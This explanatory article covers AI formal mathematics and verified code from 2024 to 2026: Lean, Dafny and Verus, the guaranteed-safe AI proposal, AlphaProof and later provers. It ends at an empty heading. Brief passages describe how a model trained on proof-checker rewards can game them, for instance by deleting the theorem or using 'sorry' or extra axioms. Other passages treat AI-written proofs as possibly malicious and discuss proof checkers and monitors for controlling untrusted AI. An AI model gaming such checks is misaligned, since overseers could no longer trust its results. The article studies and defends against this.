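# Progress in AI formal mathematics and verified code generation, 2024 to 2026

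## Machine-checked proofs and the proposal for guaranteed-safe AI

Formal verification uses computer-checkable mathematical proofs to establish that a program, a circuit or a theorem has exactly the property claimed for it. For decades it was slow work for specialists. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems wrote a growing share of these proofs, first for olympiad problems, then for research mathematics and working software. This progress is relevant to a proposal in AI safety called guaranteed safe AI, under which developers would deploy a powerful AI system only with a checkable proof that it stays within stated limits. The proposal's feasibility depends on how much of the necessary mathematics AI can write and which parts of it a computer can check.

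### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean saves mathematicians a lot of repeated manual checking and lets them build on strangers' results, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's main shared library, Mathlib, held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by June 2026, according to a talk by Lean's developers (2026).

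A definition and a one-line theorem, adapted from de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026), are enough to see the parts:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

By definition, n is odd if n equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The theorem's statement is `odd 3`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof uses 1 as the value of k, and `by decide` makes Lean check automatically that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If someone writes 2 instead of 1, Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

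`decide` is a tactic, a program that builds part of a proof. Tactics can be long and complicated, and an AI system may have written them, but nobody has to trust them. Each tactic produces a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's core logic. A small program called the kernel checks that term and does nothing else. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to Lean's reference manual.

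The core logic is simple enough for outsiders to write their own kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tests these kernels on 97 invalid proofs and a larger set of valid ones. In November 2026 it listed about three dozen kernels, including variants. Independent kernels are a useful but imperfect defence. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a flaw that let the official kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

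Many proofs, though not all, also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The chapter *Axioms* in Lean's manual describes the three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups related objects together and treats each group as one object, related members count as equal. (1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction in this way.)
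- `Classical.choice`: if a collection is not empty, one may take an element from it. Lean derives from this, with help from the other two, that every statement is either true or false.

Users can declare more axioms, and a false one would let them prove anything. The placeholder `sorry` uses such an axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. Someone planning a long proof writes `sorry` wherever an argument is still missing, and Lean accepts the file with a warning, even if the theorem is that 4 is odd. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. It also reveals when Lean has run compiled code and accepted the output unchecked, which makes the result depend on the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

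Lean's developers advise users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, like code written to deceive the reader. For high-stakes cases, they offer a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in one file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits its proof in another. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, checks the proof with the kernel and confirms that it proves the requested theorem. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only the three standard axioms.

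The result still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but is not itself proved. Here it consists of Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the person's statement. Programmers can test the software, and logicians can study the logic. The statement is harder to check because no tool can compare it with what its author meant. If the definition above had mistakenly read `n = k + 1`, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof that 4 is odd.

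### Dafny, Verus and automatic solvers

Rocq, formerly Coq, is an older proof assistant that works like Lean, with tactics that build proofs and a kernel that checks them. Programmers who verify software often choose tools that try to find the proof for them instead. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that checks the code against them. Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a language for low-level systems. In both, the programmer adds a `requires` clause for what must hold when a function is called and an `ensures` clause for what must hold when it returns. An SMT solver, an automatic tool that decides logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data, then proves as much as it can.

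Take a Dafny method meant to return the larger of two integers:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Dafny turns the code, the specification and any hints into one large formula, as the university notes *Lecture 25* explain, by working backwards from the condition at the end. If a > b, the method sets m to a, so the `ensures` clause becomes a ≥ a and a ≥ b. Otherwise it becomes b ≥ a and b ≥ b. Together:

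$$(a > b \Rightarrow a \ge a \wedge a \ge b)\;\wedge\;(a \le b \Rightarrow b \ge a \wedge b \ge b)$$

The solver, usually Z3, looks for integers that make this false. There are none, so Dafny accepts the method without the programmer writing a proof. A `requires` clause states a condition that the caller must meet. Course notes from LEAP at Chapman give the example of a division method that requires a non-zero divisor. If a caller breaks the condition, Dafny reports the error at the call, not inside the method.

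The specification of `Max` is too weak, and the solver cannot detect this. A method that returned |a| + |b| would satisfy the same `ensures` clause, since the sum is at least as large as either number. The specification also needs to require that m equals a or b.

The automation also has limits. According to Verus's guide, SMT solvers usually cannot carry out a proof by induction, the standard way to prove something about every list or every pass through a loop. The programmer has to supply the inductive argument, for instance by writing a recursive function whose `ensures` clause is the induction hypothesis. De Moura, who built Z3 before Lean, found at Microsoft that a minor edit to a large program could break a proof that had worked before.

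Relying on a Dafny or Verus result also means trusting the solver, the translation from program to formula and the compiler. Verus's developers have no plans to verify the verifier or the Rust compilers. Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted base "vast". They have an interest in the comparison, but the point is sound because Lean's kernel is much smaller than a solver. A compiled Lean program still depends on a compiler, however. The gap in convenience is also narrowing. In preliminary results from June 2026, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and was competitive on the other three.

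### Why proofs suit machine learning

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof can take years, although checking one is quick and mechanical. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) therefore described formal verification as a search problem, like those machine learning had already transformed in chess and Go. They pointed to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, another proof system, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

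Mathlib illustrates how much less time it takes to check proofs than to write them. The library has more than two million lines, de Moura told Gigante (2026) in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, and hundreds of people spent years on it. The official kernel re-checks all of it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, by the Lean Kernel Arena's measurements, and the fastest independent kernel does so in 63 seconds.

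Splitting a proof into parts shrinks the search further. Tegmark and Omohundro calculate that if finding a proof of length 2n requires searching 2²ⁿ candidates, finding its two halves separately requires searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, this reduces the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million. The saving depends on finding a good halfway point, and they expected language models to help with this by proposing informal subgoals, much as a human mathematician does.

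Quick checking matters for training as well as for search. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. The kernel can provide that reward for proofs, with little computation and as often as the trainer likes. The reward for an essay or advice has to come from human opinion or another model, and both make mistakes that the model being trained can exploit.

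Even so, the absence of kernel errors is a poor reward by itself. Rute (2025), on the Lean community's chat forum, noted that a file can pass because the theorem has been removed from it. He argued that a trainer must also check the axioms and compare the theorem before and after the attempt. A model trained on this reward will find such gaps even without intending to cheat. With the extra checks, the reward reliably shows only whether the given statement has been proved, so a model can become very good at proving statements without any practice at choosing them.

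Training also needs statements to prove, and most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose. Formalisation means rewriting informal mathematics, both statements and proofs, in a proof assistant's language. It is called autoformalisation when an AI system does it. Tegmark and Omohundro expected autoformalisation to supply large amounts of training data. It can also introduce mistranslations that go undetected, because the kernel checks only the formal version.

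### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed using proofs to control AI, because proofs are easy to check. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and that people can check its proofs without trusting it. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI would never write the proof checker. Secure hardware would refuse to run code without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro judged that AI could not yet verify code well enough for this, but expected that it soon would.

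Both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the seventeen-author paper that gave the broader programme its name. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It argues that testing alone could not give such a guarantee, because testers can miss a serious failure and conditions change after deployment.

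The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It must predict what would follow from a given output of the system, in enough detail to express the harms in question. It must cover every future effect that bears on safety, and where it simplifies, it should if possible include too much rather than too little. Without a world model, a proof can relate a system's inputs to its outputs ("the controller never sends a value above 10") but not to outcomes in the world ("nobody gets hurt").

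The model must also represent its own uncertainty. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A proof that the system is safe in the model then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it is safe in reality. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million, even when the proof is flawless. Where behaviour is too complex to predict, as with people, the model can instead list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then establish safety for all of them.

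The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, a society sets it by deliberating collectively about how much risk to bear. For a vehicle controller, the specification may be a region that the vehicle must not leave. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. An approximate formula may work until a capable system optimises against it.

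The verifier produces the guarantee, a safety certificate that others can audit. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that the system cannot fail within the model is the special case where that bound is zero. For formal proofs, the paper considers level 9 enough, since people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

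Two of the paper's examples differ greatly in difficulty. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both versions behave alike and that the new one lacks certain classes of vulnerability. The world model covers only the permitted inputs and the attacker's capabilities. For screening orders for synthetic DNA, the specification is to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model has to connect molecular structure with disease. Progress in theorem proving would greatly advance the first project, but the second would still depend on advances in biology.

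Under the proposal, AI would write much of this, mainly because people could not. Even simple guarantees about software required scarce specialists. Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem. Language models would therefore write these world models as probabilistic programs, which are code that represents uncertain events and that experts can read and audit. AI systems could also propose and criticise specifications, and produce cases in which two candidate specifications conflict.

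The paper sketches a training loop for proofs. A translation model turns statements from the mathematical and computer science literature into formal ones, and a prover tries to prove them. If the prover succeeds and the formal statement is as useful for deriving other results as the informal original, the loop counts the translation as correct and trains both models on the outcome. The usefulness condition is meant to stop the translator from scoring well by turning hard theorems into trivial ones, but it is only indirect evidence that a translation is faithful. The paper presents the system's narrowness as a safety advantage, because it would learn mathematics and computer science but little about the outside world.

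Only the proofs can be checked by anything like a kernel, a few hundred lines of code that will reject a false proof even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. If the system writes a false world model or a specification with a gap, the proof may even be easier to complete. To guard against these errors, Dalrymple and colleagues rely on human audit, explicit uncertainty, and monitors that hand control to a simpler backup when events contradict the model. Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models of open-ended settings.

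### Three questions about any proof

A claim that AI has proved a theorem, a program or a controller correct therefore needs three separate questions.

In December 2025, an AI system named Aristotle settled an open conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a machine-checked proof. According to de Moura, the mathematician Terence Tao only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture. He could do this because he had the original conjecture to compare it with. New software often has no existing text to compare a specification with, and the AI system that writes the code may also write the specification.

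A theorem about whole numbers needs no model of the world. A proof about a program needs a model of the programming language and the machine, along with assumptions about callers and attackers. For a proof about a vehicle or a laboratory, somebody has to model the physics or the biology and show that the model matches the real system.

Machine-checked proofs differ in what they establish. A proof may cover every input or only some. It may rule out crashes but not wrong answers, or it may bound the probability of failure without ruling it out. It also depends on the correctness of its trusted base, which may be a small proof-checking kernel or may include a solver, a compiler and the hardware they run on.

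## AlphaProof and the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024, two AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. AlphaProof solved three problems in algebra and number theory by writing proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at the top of the silver-medal range. A year later, developers claimed gold-medal scores for several AI systems, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich noted in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025).

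AlphaProof's method is still worth studying because it was an early large-scale test of whether a proof checker can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* sixteen months after the competition, describes the method.

### Proof search as a game

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It treats a Lean proof as a single-player game. The position is the tactic state, the text in which Lean lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, written as a line of text. Lean either rejects the tactic or runs it and returns a new state. The game ends when no goals remain or the allotted computation runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs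 score better.

Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad makes a short example. For real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, it asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

The proof in Hubert and colleagues' supplement has two tactics. The first introduces Mathlib's weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that the product of the four powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This removes the awkward exponents. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for polynomial inequalities, with facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. Lean then reports no remaining goals, and the game ends with a score of −2. Most of the ingenuity is in choosing the theorem and the hints, because Mathlib already contains the theorem and `nlinarith` automates the remaining algebra.

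A neural network with three billion parameters reads the tactic state and produces a policy, which suggests tactics, and a value, which estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Neither output has to be reliable, since Lean tests every tactic.

The network guides a search through a tree in which each node is a tactic state and each branch is a tactic. In every round, the search walks down from the original theorem to a state it has not yet expanded. The network suggests six tactics there. Lean discards the invalid ones, and the search merges any that lead to the same state. The value estimate for the new state then updates every state on the path above it. On the way down, the search chooses at each state s the tactic a with the highest value of

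$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. If an estimated T tactics remain, Q is 0.99 to the power T − 1, so a proof one step from the end scores 1 and a proof 101 steps from the end scores about 0.37. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries the tactic, as counted by N(s, a). The factor c(s) sets the size of the bonus, and π is the probability that the network gave the tactic. In the supplement, the temperature τ is 200, which makes the π term almost equal for all the suggested tactics. The network's probabilities therefore affect the search mainly by determining which tactics are suggested.

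AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's chess search in two ways. First, AlphaProof samples more tactics from the network at states it visits often, because the number of possible tactics in a Lean state is unlimited, unlike the number of legal moves in a chess position. Second, it has no opponent and a perfect simulator, so it never has to commit to a move. It keeps one growing tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state.

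### When a goal splits

Many tactics split a goal into several subgoals. For example, to prove "P and Q", AlphaProof has to prove P and Q separately. It creates a separate state for each subgoal and temporarily closes the others with a private placeholder, so it can work on one at a time.

An ordinary state needs only one successful tactic, but a split requires every subgoal to be proved. At a split, the search therefore replaces Q with 1 − Q in the formula and first tries the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. This avoids wasting effort on the easier subgoals if that one turns out to be impossible.

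AlphaProof scores a split by its hardest subgoal, not by the total. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need four tactics each, while another leaves two that need one and seven. Both total eight, but the first split scores −4 and the second −7. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Balanced parts also give the largest saving in Tegmark and Omohundro's calculation about proofs cut in half.

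To make sure no placeholder remains, the researchers run the standard Lean program on the full theorem and finished proof and confirm that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

### From one million problems to 80 million

Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning required many problems to attempt because each proof starts from a different statement, unlike games of chess, which all start from the same position. People had written too few olympiad-style problems in Lean.

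The team therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro language model to translate problems from ordinary prose into Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. For about 50 of these, the experts also wrote out their reasoning, which Gemini used as a pattern to write explanations for the others. This produced about 7,000 training examples.

The next stage used AlphaProof to improve the translator. The translator repeatedly translated problems that already had a correct Lean version. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. Successful translations and their reasoning became training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

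This test can accept an unfaithful translation because any two true statements are logically equivalent, even if one is about primes and the other about triangles. A strong prover could show that they are equivalent by proving each one separately. A weak prover working on hard problems is less likely to do this.

The finished pipeline turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. It translated each problem in several ways, and the team reran it whenever the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer, as in "find all n such that...", the pipeline inserted a plausible answer.

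Many of these translations were probably wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the team gave the translator one attempt at each of 50 past IMO problems, and Lean experts judged 60% of the results correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the overall rate was 64%.

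A wrong translation can still be useful for training. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is always even, and the translator writes n² + 1 by mistake. The new statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with n = 2, which gives it a correct example of how to refute a claim about even numbers. If the translator instead leaves out a condition, the result may be a harder theorem, an easier one or a false one. In each case, the kernel accepts only valid arguments about the statement as written, so AlphaProof still trains on correct arguments. "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations," Hubert told Ars Technica in Krywko's *DeepMind's latest* (2025). The blog post *alphaproof and the imo* likewise says that the team just needed many problems stated in Lean.

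AlphaProof could learn to prove theorems using the output of a translator that was often wrong. Translation errors matter when someone wants an answer to the original question, because a proof that n² + 1 is sometimes odd doesn't help someone who asked about n² + n. For the same reason, nobody could have relied on that translator to state a safety property.

### The training loop

During the main training, a program called the matchmaker chose a statement, set a computing budget and assigned AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove the statement, with equal probability. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof always proved or never solved, and it retired any that AlphaProof had disproved, which removed false translations. It increased the budget for hard statements after each failure.

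AlphaProof learned only from verified proofs and disproofs. From each one, its policy learned which tactic had worked in each state, and its value function learned to predict how many tactics remained. A tenth of each training batch came from human proofs in Mathlib.

A TPU-day is one tensor processing unit, Google's AI chip, running for a day. The main training, in which AlphaProof learned to prove the problems, took about 80,000 TPU-days. Translating the problems into formal statements took more, about 100,000.

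Training also reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions could not match that even with far more. As training progressed, AlphaProof also solved a larger share of the problems in benchmarks it had not trained on.

### Practising on variants of a hard problem

Some problems remained out of reach even with a long search. For these, the team used test-time reinforcement learning, in which the network continues to train after it has received the problem. It works as follows:

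1. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, guided by 791 example pairs. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, suggest a useful intermediate result or look for an analogy. A separate program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and goals.
2. Lean removes variants with invalid syntax. Promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, serve as starting points for more variants. After up to 15 rounds, there are hundreds of thousands.
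3. A copy of the trained network practises on the variants and the original problem together. It tries to prove or disprove each one and learns from its successes, as in the main training.
4. The matchmaker keeps returning the copy to the original problem. When the copy finds a proof, work on that problem and its variants stops.

Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to approach a hard problem through related and often simpler ones. Like the translations, the variants can be false or irrelevant without compromising the final proof, because they affect only what the network learns, and Lean still checks the proof against the original statement.

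### The olympiad result

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had told the team that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not translate them. Problem 5 was so hard to express in Lean that the experts did not succeed on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

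| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Not solved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not solved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Kontorovich explains that the formal statement of such a problem must already contain the specific answer. Otherwise, if the task is to find the set of all integers with some property, a prover can reply "the set of all integers with that property", and Lean will accept this because every set equals itself.

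These answers came from a public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could also run Python code. It generated 500 candidates for each problem, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. For problem 2, which was to find all pairs of numbers with a certain property, the answer that remained was the single pair (1, 1).

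The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions under the official rules and gave each full points. Only five contestants solved problem 6. Gowers, an IMO gold medalist and Fields Medalist, called one of the system's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art" in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

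The comparison with human medallists favours the AI systems. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours each, and only the geometry solution would have met that limit. AlphaProof's three solutions earned 21 points, one short of silver, and the two systems' combined score was one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary material, including incircles and congruence, so experts could not state many olympiad problems in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 uses its own geometry language. A language model suggests extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. For problem 4, it added one point that created a right angle and revealed several pairs of similar triangles. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and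 Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. By December 2025, the agent described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had surpassed it using 0.004% as much training data.

### Benchmark results

Past problems give a larger sample than a single competition. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems written in Lean by people: miniF2F, from high-school competitions; formal-imo, with 258 past IMO problems outside geometry; and 189 Putnam problems from PutnamBench. The first two rows below give results with ordinary search, and the last two give results with test-time reinforcement learning added.

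| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the strongest earlier result on the same Putnam problems, solving 5.3%. AlphaProof solved five times as many with two minutes on one chip. DeepSeek's system had already reached 88.9% on miniF2F, though possibly on a different version of the problems.

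Test-time training added about 15 percentage points to the 12-hour search on both of the harder collections, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. Extending ordinary search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had added 10.5 points on formal-imo. At the same gain per doubling, another 1,000-fold increase would have added about 12 points without any variants. Gains from search often shrink as computing increases, so the variants may have contributed much more than this estimate implies. The table does not show how much they contributed, because it does not compare the two methods with equal computing.

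The results also varied widely by subject. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems in formal-imo and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Both unsolved problems in 2024 were also in combinatorics. Translation may partly explain this, since the translator was weakest in combinatorics and AlphaProof probably had fewer faithful examples to learn from. Hubert and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate this effect from the difficulty of the proofs.

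Even statements written by people contained errors. The team found that some problems in miniF2F were false as written and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can earn credit without solving the intended problem. The team corrected these problems for its own tests. It also found errors in PutnamBench, which the benchmark's maintainers then fixed.

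Memorisation is another concern with old problems. The team kept all Lean code out of the initial training and removed from the translated collection any problems that closely resembled the test problems. The initial training text may still have included prose solutions to some past olympiad problems. The 2024 competition is stronger evidence against memorisation because its problems were not yet public when AlphaProof's main training ended.

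### Cost, readability and scope

Hubert and colleagues name AlphaProof's computing requirements as a major limit. Few academic groups could afford to train it, and its hardest proofs took days each. They also point out that competition problems use a fixed set of familiar concepts. Research often requires new definitions and theories, and mathematicians have to judge which ones are interesting. AlphaProof's reward did not train it to create or judge them.

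Marta Macho-Stadler, a mathematician at the University of the Basque Country, commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain. She said the checking of results set AlphaProof apart from other AI systems. Checking made its proofs trustworthy but not readable.

In May 2025, Kontorovich and Hubert tried AlphaProof on a project to formalise results about prime numbers. Kontorovich needed a proof that the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of primes, has absolute value at least 1 near the point s = 1. For a specialist, this follows immediately from a theorem already in Mathlib, which states that the function grows without limit there, but writing out the details in Lean is laborious. AlphaProof found a very long proof that Lean accepted but that even an expert could barely follow. Kontorovich did not mind, because he already knew the result was true and needed only a proof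 that compiled.

In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread started by Wieser (2025), one of AlphaProof's developers, a reader, Timothy Chow, reported that a proof he copied from the supplement into Lean gave an error. Another reader explained that a tactic in the proof had changed since AlphaProof wrote it, and Wieser replied that the paper listed the version to use. The proof was still correct, but anyone who wanted to keep it working in a growing library would have to update it, which is harder when nobody can follow the proof.

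Google DeepMind later made AlphaProof part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, which it presented in May 2026. The system combines AlphaProof with general-purpose language models, which mathematicians can now use for much of the same work. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, credits many recent advances to such models without special mathematical training. AlphaProof Nexus has resolved long-standing open problems with computer-checked proofs, according to Aarhus University, where one of its co-authors works. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) gives an example involving a question of Erdős about sums of numbers with restricted digits. In one recorded attempt, AlphaProof proved three of the five goals in a proof outline and reported the other two as still open.

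## Lean provers in 2025, from olympiad gold to the prime number theorem

AlphaProof built its proofs one tactic at a time, testing each in Lean before choosing the next. Several of the strongest provers of 2025 instead used a language model to write a whole proof, then revise it using Lean's error messages. They also split hard theorems into lemmas, which are smaller results proved separately. Formal provers solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score. In September 2025, an AI agent formalised the prime number theorem by following a detailed plan that people had written.

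### Whole proofs and lemmas

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a weakness in each approach. A prover that works step by step gets feedback from Lean after every step, but has little room to plan. A model that writes the whole proof can plan it, especially if it first reasons at length in ordinary language, but it usually gets no feedback until it has finished. The remedy was to give the model Lean's error messages and let it revise.

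Without revision, ByteDance's Seed-Prover system needed 8,192 attempts to solve problem 2 of the 2022 olympiad. With up to 16 revisions per attempt, it found a proof using only as much computing as 64 to 256 attempts. The revisions ranged from correcting Lean syntax to changing the whole line of argument.

The gain from revision was smaller for the open-source model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025). With 32 attempts per problem, its larger version solved 88.1% of the miniF2F benchmark without revision and 90.4% with it, according to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), so revision removed about a fifth of the failures. A version with eight billion parameters solved 84.6%, more than DeepSeek's prover, which was 80 times larger.

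Lemmas make revision easier. This small example, adapted from Chen and colleagues, shows how Seed-Prover lays out a proof:

```lean
lemma step1 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by ring
lemma step2 : 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 := by ring
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by linarith [step1, step2]
```

The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `linarith` combines the two lemmas into the theorem. If Lean rejects `step2`, the model can rewrite it and keep the proof of `step1`. Seed-Prover also stores proved lemmas in a pool for later attempts at the same theorem. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) had already used reinforcement learning to train a model to divide theorems into subgoals.

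For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures, for instance that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has a few thousand proved lemmas, and it passes the most promising few hundred to the main attempt. The lemmas it rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones. AlphaProof had also trained on variants of a hard problem, but these affected only what its network learned, whereas Seed-Prover can use its lemmas directly in the final proof.

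Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, still searched for proofs step by step, using a tree search much like AlphaProof's. It also had a lemma pipeline, which Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes. A language model writes an informal proof, rearranges it into lemmas with very short proofs and translates their statements into Lean. It corrects any statements that Lean rejects, and the search then tries to prove each lemma. If the theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that were proved and replaces or adds to the rest.

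This process can repair faulty reasoning. In one informal argument, Aristotle variously used "decreasing" to mean that a sequence falls at every step, never rises, or falls at some point. A human reader might miss the inconsistency, but Lean requires an exact definition for each use, and Aristotle corrected the argument while formalising it.

### Formal and informal gold medals

At the 2025 olympiad, five perfect solutions were enough for a gold medal. Aristotle solved every problem except the sixth, with machine-checked proofs. ByteDance took part by official invitation and had four solutions by the deadline of 18 July. Its Seed-Prover solved problems 3, 4 and 5, and a separate geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds. Seed-Prover proved problem 1 after the deadline, bringing ByteDance's total to five.

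As with AlphaProof, people wrote the problem statements in Lean for both systems, and a language model proposed answers where a problem asked for one. In Harmonic's evaluation, people formalised only these statements, and Aristotle wrote the statements of its own lemmas.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level, but their systems wrote solutions in ordinary language for human judges to mark, and nobody had to translate the problems into Lean for them. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, and Google DeepMind solved five problems with a version of Gemini Deep Think tuned for mathematics. These results are better evidence than the formal ones that AI can handle problems as people pose them, but they give less assurance that each proof is correct.

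Kontorovich concluded that AI systems do not need formal verification to solve olympiad problems, but he still wants it for research. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and he would have to check all 100 to find the wrong one. He would rather have ten formally verified papers a year, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to know that they matched what he meant.

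### What miniF2F and PutnamBench measure

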